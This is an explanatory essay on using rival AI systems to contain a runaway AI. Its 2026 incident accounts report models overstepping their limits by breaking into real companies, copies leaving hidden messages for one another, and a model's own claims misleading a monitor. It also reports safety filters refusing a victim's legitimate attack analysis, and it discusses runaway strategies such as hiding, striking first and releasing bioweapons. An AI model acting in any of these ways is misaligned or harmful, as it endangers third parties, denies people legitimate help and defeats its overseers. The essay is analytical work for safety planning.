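# Rival AI systems as a check on a runaway AI, and the risk of war between them

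## What a runaway AI is, and who might be set against it

A runaway AI system is one that acts outside its developer's control and resists attempts to stop it. The developer is whoever trained the system, whether a company, a laboratory or a state project. Since at least 2007, people have proposed setting other AI systems against a runaway. The developer could run another system to hunt it down, and rival developers could use theirs. A counter-system is any AI system that people use to find, contain or stop a runaway. Some writers count on counter-systems as a safeguard, while others expect them to side with the runaway or to fight it in a war that harms people.

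Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how such a contest might begin. They sort several dozen routes from AI to global catastrophe by how capable the AI is at the time. The relevant stage is "young AI", a system somewhat above human ability but short of superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A young AI has turned against its creators and escaped onto the internet, but it cannot yet take over the world. They think its natural strategy is to hide while it improves itself and gathers resources.

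A runaway AI has two kinds of enemy, people and other AIs. People would search for it and might shut down the internet, cut off electricity worldwide or even launch nuclear strikes, though Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI clever enough to escape to have prepared for these measures. They think the most immediate risk to the runaway is another AI. Its owners probably still have its code, so they can make a copy and give it the goal of finding and stopping the original. The copy may be as powerful as the original, so Turchin and Denkenberger add that "this could be a route to AI war".

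They write about copying source code, but in today's systems the part that matters is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run a copy. If an AI escapes, the developer therefore still has everything it had before, and the runaway can multiply wherever it finds computers to run on. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, suggest that a developer who has lost control could, as a fallback, restart the system from a backup with slightly altered goals. They are lukewarm about it. An earlier debate about "beneficial" computer viruses, written to disable harmful ones, ended with the view that the beneficial virus would spread much less than the harmful one and do damage of its own.

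The usual explanation for a runaway AI is that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those its developers intended. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the exact goals hardly matter at this early stage. A system bent on making paperclips and a thoroughly benevolent one would both try to avoid shutdown, gain power and keep competitors from appearing, because those steps help with almost any goal. Rivals can also push a runaway to attack early. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that projects are perhaps seven days apart, so a runaway has little time to hide and good reason to strike first. They expect a hurried system to choose crude methods such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple bioweapon. A counter-system that works with its owners has an advantage for as long as it stays loyal, because it doesn't have to hide from them or fight them.

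### One system or many

Rivals can check a runaway AI only if they exist and are strong enough. For years, the best-known writers on the subject expected no such rivals. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in AI safety, thought AI would improve steadily until one system could improve itself. Each improvement would make that system better at designing its next version, so the gains would compound, and it would soon outperform every other system by many orders of magnitude.

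Whether the leading AI has a close rival depends largely on the speed of this takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "hard" takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a "soft" one lasts years. A rival six months behind would be close to the leader in a takeoff lasting ten years, but in one lasting a month, the leader would finish before the rival started.

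Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, explains why someone might expect a fast takeoff. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a scale he made up, where nematodes score 1 and modern humans 100, cows score 90 and *Homo erectus* 99.9, so nearly everything of practical interest happens near the top of the scale. He also doesn't think the human level is a ceiling. A bigger brain has trouble fitting through the birth canal, but a programmer can add a zero to the number of simulated neurons. This argument from analogy gives a reason to think that small differences in design can have enormous effects, but it leaves open how long engineers will need to find them, and the length of takeoff depends on that.

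The leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests in America as the model, since a few hundred men had twice brought down an empire of millions. Others objected that disease and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. One reply was that a runaway AI would find local allies too. Self-improvement may not be necessary. Turchin and Denkenberger cite several writers who think a system could get such a lead by designing weapons or by being very good at strategy, although they expect that kind of lead to be less overwhelming.

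A developer or system that used its lead to lock out all competitors would form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also count. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run and sees real benefits in one, such as an end to arms races. But his account of the drawbacks suggests an argument for rival AIs. When one state among many goes bad, other states can intervene, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours can overtake it. None of these protections would exist in a singleton that went bad.

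The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or developers are powerful and none is dominant. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this picture in a long debate with Yudkowsky. According to the reading group's guide *Superintelligence 6*, he later reviewed Bostrom's book and again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarizes the view fairly before arguing against part of it. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, one project is very unlikely to out-invent everyone else combined, and ideas spread through trade and theft, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. There would therefore always be other systems only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions would form to hold the leader back.

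Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in the discussion under Grace's post. He thought very fast change could well produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself holding 90% after those resources were drastically revalued. If change was slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This seems right. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that rivals would matter in a slow takeoff, or thinks they would help much in one that was over in days. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the number of projects running at the same time may matter more than speed.

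### Safety in numbers

The best-known attempt to act on the multipolar picture was the founding of OpenAI. A biography of Elon Musk, which Greenspun (2023) quotes in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, describes a dinner at which the founders asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones would be safer. They chose many, because they thought competing systems would check and balance each other. OpenAI (2015) then announced that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and promised to share its patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence a day later with a more cautious ending, "as is possible safely".

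Musk and his co-chair Sam Altman defended the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have a superpower that others lacked. Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that humanity keeps its bad elements in check because most people are good and act together, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

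The answer covers two dangers, a wicked user and a system out of control, but the analogy fits the wicked user better. Most people are decent for reasons that have nothing to do with software, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect that most AIs would be decent. Musk offered a partial explanation in the part of the interview that Elektor reported. He hoped that AI would develop as an extension of each person, as email and phone apps already are, rather than as a large central intelligence that is "kind of an other". If that worked, AIs would be about as good and as bad as their owners. The argument also requires the many systems to be roughly equal in strength, which depends on the speed of takeoff.

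Alexander questioned both points within a week of the announcement. He granted that OpenAI's model made the most sense if AI improved slowly and people could adjust the systems as they went. In a hard takeoff, he saw no point in making sure everyone had an AI, because soon afterwards nobody would "have" the AIs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, came to accept part of this. In a message that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He thought it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness against Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a fast takeoff is unlikely because knowledge grows only through contact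 with the world. He also argued that early human-level systems would be hard to hide and that other AIs would be good at detecting them.

None of these exchanges is mainly about runaways. Bostrom, a critic of the argument, describes a version that is in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In that version, if many people in many countries build AI systems of comparable ability, one of the systems can escape its controls without causing extreme damage, because there will be other AIs, "presumably under human control, to hem it in". Bostrom called this line of thought quite problematic, and one way he thought it could fail was that the other AIs might not be under human control.

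### AI police

Turchin and colleagues develop the same intuition into something closer to a design. They object that most work on AI safety is local, explaining how to make one system safe but doing nothing about the systems other people build. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth, and they find four kinds. The world could ban advanced AI. It could let the first superintelligence prevent any others. It could make people part of the AI, by augmenting them or by copying human minds into computers. Or it could rely on a "net of AIs as AI police", in which many systems balance one another and together stop any one of them from growing without limit.

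They compare the net to an immune system, which keeps a single cancerous cell from multiplying. The net works because its members together are much more intelligent than any lone runaway. In the version they draw from OpenAI's founding ideas, the teams that build the systems share data and results freely, so no member gets far ahead and outsiders tend to fall behind. If one AI then leaves to improve itself in secret, the rest will still be more intelligent for some time, "probably enough to stop the rogue AI". They can also watch the easy routes to more power, such as buying up hardware, and close them off. The net also insures against a mistake in any one system's goals, since the other members will have different goals.

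The AI police would already be on patrol when an AI escaped, whereas the developer in the 2018 scenario makes the emergency copy hurriedly afterward. The arrangement requires many superhuman AIs that all gain from cooperating, have some peaceful way to settle disputes, and find it worthwhile to maintain the police. Turchin and colleagues think it would work differently depending on the number of members. Two AIs might settle into something like the Cold War, a few dozen would resemble today's nation-states, and billions of weaker ones would deal with each other much as people do. Turchin and colleagues also concede that a single dangerous AI could act locally and fast, for instance by making a lethal virus, before a balance of power had any effect. They hope enough mutual surveillance would catch this. The main question they leave open is whether the net would be stable, collapse into war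 or shrink to one AI dictator.

### What the safeguard needs

The emergency copy, the rival developer's system and the standing police force all depend on much the same conditions:

1. Someone notices the escape while there is still time to act on it.
2. A system of comparable ability exists, and the runaway has not already gained a decisive strategic advantage.
3. People choose a suitable counter-system. It might be a copy of the runaway, another developer's model, or a specialised program of the kind that the AI researcher Yann LeCun favours.
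4. The counter-system can win. This turns partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how cheap it is to do harm in a given domain compared with preventing it.
5. The counter-system takes the human side. The alternative is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the interests of the people they are meant to serve.
6. The contest does not escalate into a war, whether in computer networks, in the economy or with physical weapons, that harms the people it was supposed to protect.

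## Noticing the escape and tracing it to a developer

Before anyone can use a counter-system, someone has to know that an AI has escaped. The first sign would probably be damage, such as stolen data or a failing power grid, and responders would have to establish that an AI was responsible rather than human hackers. They would need to find the computers it was running on and identify its developer, which can run a copy and knows the most about how the model behaves. They would also need to know whether a person or a state was directing it, because sending a counter-system against a foreign government's tool is an attack on that government.

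Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. For example, some developers publish their models' weights, and tracing an attack to one of these "open-weight" models reveals very little about who is using it, or whether it is acting without a user.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has tried to find out how officials would cope with this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from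 RAND and elsewhere.

The scenario has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

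In all four runs, the main question in the first turn was who had carried out the attack. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a runaway AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess might make an enemy of the partner it most needed. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

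Once the groups knew they were facing a runaway AI, all of them wanted to attack it, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible after the agents had spread so far. They wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly, to learn where they came from and whether their release was an accident. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for private AI companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement with the developers. In every run, some participants argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI. Every group also wanted a back channel to China that was already in place when the crisis began.

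The exercise is good evidence of how much depends on attribution, but it can't show whether attribution is feasible, because the organisers told the players the answer at the start of the second turn. In 2026, several developers had to work it out for themselves, and most took much longer than a week.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, its model Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One version attacked a company that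 happened to share its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database.

The oldest incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August. It had found the other three, the earliest from April, in late July. Each run had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the models had finished long before anyone noticed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and it identified three incidents within a day. It notified the victims on 27 July, and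 the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

That search missed the January incident. Staff found it only when they were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the other three incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar severity. OpenAI's admission had prompted Anthropic to look, but no rival's AI had detected or pursued anything.

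The only quick response came from PyPI, the public repository where Mythos 5 had published its package, rather than from any AI developer. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, without needing to know that an AI had uploaded it. Ordinary security can therefore limit some of the damage before anyone has identified the AI or its developer, although in this case 15 systems had already installed the package.

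A real runaway would be harder to notice. Anthropic had complete transcripts of what its models did, but a developer would have none from a model running on stolen computers. Claude also did not try to hide its actions, while Turchin and Denkenberger expect hiding to be a runaway's main strategy. On the other hand, nobody was watching these tests closely as they ran. Anthropic has since built monitors that check a model's actions live and can block them, and it found that they reliably catch this behaviour.

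Another type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, did worse and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Any counter-system that has to judge a suspected AI partly by that AI's own account could be misled in the same way.

It also took Anthropic a while to understand why its models had done this. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude seemed to have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It had changed its mind by September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had been reckless and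 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. RAND's players wanted to know within days whether an attack was an accident. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong even though it had the model and the transcripts and wasn't working in an emergency.

According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise by the testing firm Irregular. Google found out about two months later, in late July, when Irregular told it following OpenAI's disclosure. The public learned of it only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but said it had not needed to disclose the incident publicly because the model had stopped each time it recognised a real company and had done no damage. But a rival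 that doesn't know about an incident can't look for similar behaviour in its own models or help with the search.

Less is known about Meta. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported on 5 August that Meta had confirmed the incident, and attributed it to a configuration error. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta would not give further details of what the model did, according to public radio station WUWM (2026). An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified "all relevant labs" in late July, which suggests that Meta found out at about the same time as Google. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a rival's AI was involved.

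Irregular had also run the tests in which Claude got out. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the firm's affected clients. Developers who rely on the same tester can all miss the same mistake, so four developers may provide far fewer than four independent checks. A government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, did catch one case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model access.

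### The intruder at Hugging Face

The OpenAI case comes closest to a runaway, and it is the only one where the victim noticed first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but not whose model it was. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

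No person had ordered the break-in. OpenAI had been testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of very hard hacking problems. When the models got stuck, they looked for the answers elsewhere. Hugging Face took a few days to discover that an AI was responsible, and learned these details from OpenAI about ten days after the attack on 11 July.

OpenAI had been slow to understand its own evidence. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the chronology. In May, separate copies of a research model began leaving one another messages on an internal server, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the response did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June,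 and that on-call staff decided the tests could continue. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI's security team cleaned and rebuilt it and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the copies were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

Another alert on 19 July led to a full investigation, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. People had noticed parts of the problem at least three times before anyone recognised an escape. The failed clean-up in July is particularly worrying for anyone planning to use a counter-system, because responders who understand only part of the problem may remove one foothold and think they have finished.

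Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test runs and quarantine the research model's weights. The copies were working inside OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI didn't need another AI to track them down. A runaway AI that had taken its weights elsewhere would be harder to switch off, even after its developer had identified it.

A rival's model helped the victim, Hugging Face, analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the blocked models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing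 company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

This is the nearest any of the 2026 cases came to using a rival's AI as a counter-system. GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the attack but did not help trace it to OpenAI, and Z.ai did not have to agree to anything because the model's weights were already public. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that the victim of an OpenAI model could not turn to OpenAI's models for help. He thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be doing the opposite. Hugging Face did not object to safety filters on commercial models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident.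 That seems the better lesson, because a rival's system is no use in an emergency if its filters block the defender's requests as malicious, and it is hard to negotiate an exception during an attack.

### Rivals as inspectors

Rival developers might do more good by examining each other's models before one escapes. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models.

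*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside two Claude models. The researchers examined whether the models would flatter users, help with crimes, leak information about wrongdoing or try to preserve themselves, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. A version of Claude acting as an auditing agent did much of the testing, holding thousands of long simulated conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude scored the results, in nearly all cases without being told which model it was judging.

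They found no model from either company egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more troubling. With a system prompt that encouraged cooperation, they often helped a simulated user plan a terrorist attack or make a bomb, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was prone to some flattery.

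OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with other models, including o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were the best at sticking to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

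Commercial rivalry does not seem to have spoiled the exercise, since each company published results in which the other's models beat its own. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can think of every useful test, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered specialised areas that OpenAI had not prioritised. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted more of this kind of work.

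Rivalry limits the access companies give each other to their models. Both companies worked through the interface that any paying programmer can use, although each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. This is a serious gap because private reasoning was a main source of evidence when both companies reconstructed the 2026 incidents.

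The models in the exercise were also already on the market. The research model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only, and so was one of the four Claude models that got out. A rival with access only to public products would not have seen either. Even full access doesn't guarantee that a tester will find the problem. Anthropic concedes that its own checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A competitor that tests differently might have thought of such an exercise, but it would have needed access to the model in time.

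In summer 2026, Anthropic ran the closest successor to the 2025 exercise, a one-sided set of simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour in its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Developers can also learn from a competitor's published failures. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a test based partly on the Hugging Face attack and ran Claude through it.

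Both companies asked outside research groups that do not compete with them to investigate the incidents. METR and Redwood Research examined the OpenAI case. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from well outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Either company seems very unlikely to give a competitor that much access. The arrangement proved useful before METR's investigation was complete, since the January break-in came to light only because Anthropic had to compile the transcripts.

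## How close behind a rival has to be

Even if people have noticed an escape and know which system is responsible, a rival's AI can help only if it is strong enough. That depends on how far its developer is behind and how quickly AI is improving.

### The seven-day estimate

Turchin and Denkenberger calculated their figure of seven days between projects from a rough count of who is trying to build general AI. They counted around ten main players, about 100 groups, and probably thousands of individuals. They took 100 as the number of serious teams and assumed that all of them would succeed within two years of one another, at even intervals. Dividing 730 days by 100 teams gives about seven days.

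Real projects don't finish at even intervals. If each team is equally likely to finish on any day of the two years, the chance that the winner leads the runner-up by more than *x* days is (1 − *x*/*T*)^*n*, where *T* is the length of the period in days and *n* is the number of teams. With 100 teams and 730 days, the median lead is about five days, and the chance of a lead longer than 30 days is 1.5%.

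The number of teams matters much more than this correction. Training a leading model now costs so much that only a few developers are in contention. If five teams finish at random times within a 180-day period, the median lead is about 23 days, and the chance of a lead longer than 30 days rises to 40%.

The assumption of an even spread is also doubtful. Finishing dates could easily cluster, with most teams in the middle and a few very early or very late. The average gap would still be about a week, but the gap between first and second would be much larger. If 100 finishing dates follow a bell curve about two years wide, the winner beats the runner-up by about seven weeks on average. The closeness of the other 99 teams to one another would do little to check a runaway AI from the leading developer.

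Turchin and Denkenberger also give a reason to expect shorter gaps. When one side launches, its competitor hurries to launch too, even with a system that isn't fully ready and may therefore be less safe. They cite the telephone patent and the race to bring back samples from the Moon, in which the competitors were only hours apart. This is plausible for nearly finished projects, but hurrying won't help a team that still has a year of work left.

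### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* days, a lead of *L* days makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. The figures below illustrate that formula and are not forecasts.

| Capability doubles every | 7-day lead | 23-day lead | 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| month | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| week | 2 times | 10 times | 145,000 times |
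| day | 128 times | 8 million times | 10^36 times |

The top row is close to the recent pace on one measure. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the software organisation Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that the length of task the best closed models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a seven-day lead gives almost no advantage. The last figure in the bottom row is unrealistic, because any real system would run short of chips and electricity long before it had improved that much, and a rival can catch up once the leader stalls.

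METR, an evaluation organisation, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If everyone speeds up equally, a rival four months behind is missing about twice as much progress as before. If only the leader speeds up, the rival also falls further behind in months.

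A lead in capability also doesn't guarantee victory. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that seven days would be enough for a decisive advantage, because a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself. They expect several takeoffs to overlap chaotically. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, notes that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but the first bomb test came only in 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Rivals have time to respond while a breakthrough is becoming a weapon, and they need only enough power to resist. The point about breakthroughs is fair, but the comparison is a weaker guide to what an AI would do with a monopoly, because the United States had political and moral reasons for restraint that a runaway AI might not share.

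### The polarity problem

A leading AI might not wait for its rivals to catch up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether the future will contain one dominant AI or several. They assume that a power-seeking AI will want to disable any system that could later interfere with its plans, and they ask whether it would have time to do so.

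In their simplest model there are two AIs, and each takes equally long to reach the point where it can act. The leader then needs time to plan and carry out an attack. The rival needs time to build a defence, but it reaches that point later. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the rival is seven days behind and needs three days to defend itself. It will be safe on day 10, which is soon enough if the leader's attack takes 30 days. If the attack takes five days, the leader disables the rival two days before it can start defending itself. Because the rival starts late, it is at a disadvantage even when defending is as quick as attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects the lag to be months and both attack and defence to take days. Under the probabilities they assign to this person, the leader has at least a 92% chance of ending up with no rival.

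In this model, takeoff speed doesn't directly affect how close behind a rival has to be, because both AIs spend the same time in takeoff. Speed can still be crucial, as is usually thought, because it affects how long an attack takes. An AI that emerges from a fast takeoff is likely to be more capable and so to need less time to attack, while the lag still depends mostly on when people started their projects. A seven-day lag could be harmless if an attack takes a month, but fatal if it takes an afternoon.

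People can change some of these quantities. Developers can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems beforehand, which gives a defender a head start. Limiting the leader's resources can also help, even if it slows everyone equally. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the rival lags by 51, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer and the lag stays at 51 days, the attack takes 150 days but the rival is ready after 126.

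The leader also has to want to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it usually would, unless failure brought a serious penalty such as retaliation or the loss of trade. Extra rivals make an attack less attractive because the leader has to divide its resources and defeat every rival. A leader with a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating all five, if the outcomes are independent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has a further reason to defend itself first, because a stronger system may already be preparing to attack it.

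### Attacking before it is ready

An opposite argument is that close rivals make an AI attack sooner. In this scenario, many AIs with incompatible goals fight one another, and only one can get what it wants. Each AI grows more powerful over time, but new competitors keep appearing.

Suppose a runaway has a 2% chance of overpowering humanity today, and that chance doubles every year. If it succeeds, it must still beat any other AIs, and each AI is equally likely to win. If the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half each year, the runaway does better to wait. After three years it has a 16% chance against humanity and there are about 3.4 contenders, so its overall chance is almost 5%. But if the number triples each year, there are 27 contenders after three years, and its overall chance has fallen to 0.6%. It would then do best to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail.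 An AI that improves slowly therefore has more reason to attack early, despite poor odds, than one that improves fast. It also has reason not to wait because its developer's next version will probably replace it and may have different goals.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think more rivals would make an AI cautious, whereas on this argument they would make it reckless. The disagreement is about whether defence works. In their model, an AI that completes its defence is safe from then on, while in the battle royale no position is safe and waiting only brings more enemies. A runaway hiding on stolen computers seems closer to the battle royale, since people are hunting it and it can't openly build up defences. An AI has much less reason to gamble if it can make a deal with its rivals, or if its goals are modest enough to achieve without defeating them.

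If AIs attack too early, most of the attacks will fail, and people will learn from them. They could improve security, disconnect vulnerable systems or stop building the kind of AI responsible. Other AIs might help, because each has an interest in stopping whichever one is closest to winning. People would probably notice a takeover at some point if it took years and involved many contenders. Still, the break-ins of 2026 show that people can miss individual attempts for months.

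The warnings could do great harm. A young AI in a hurry has to rely on crude weapons, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that causing a global catastrophe might be its most effective way to keep competitors from appearing in many places, since it would stop the teams building them. An engineered disease could kill millions of people without bringing the AI that released it any closer to power. A more patient AI might provoke a competitor into a limited attack to frighten people into shutting down rival projects.

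The risk also adds up over many attempts, even if each one is unlikely to succeed. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each are about as dangerous as one attempt with a 40% chance. So close rivals protect people only if they make each attempt much less likely to succeed, or if people use the early failures to make later attempts harder.

### The gaps in 2026

The leading American developers are close in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index of capability. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the index doesn't reliably show who was ahead.

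The leading AI developers were further apart by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores on another combined measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between.

Most careful measurements of lag compare closed models with open-weight ones, which are especially relevant because anyone with enough computers can run them to counter a runaway AI. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models were four months behind. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The estimate rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the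 leading model, not just tie with it statistically.

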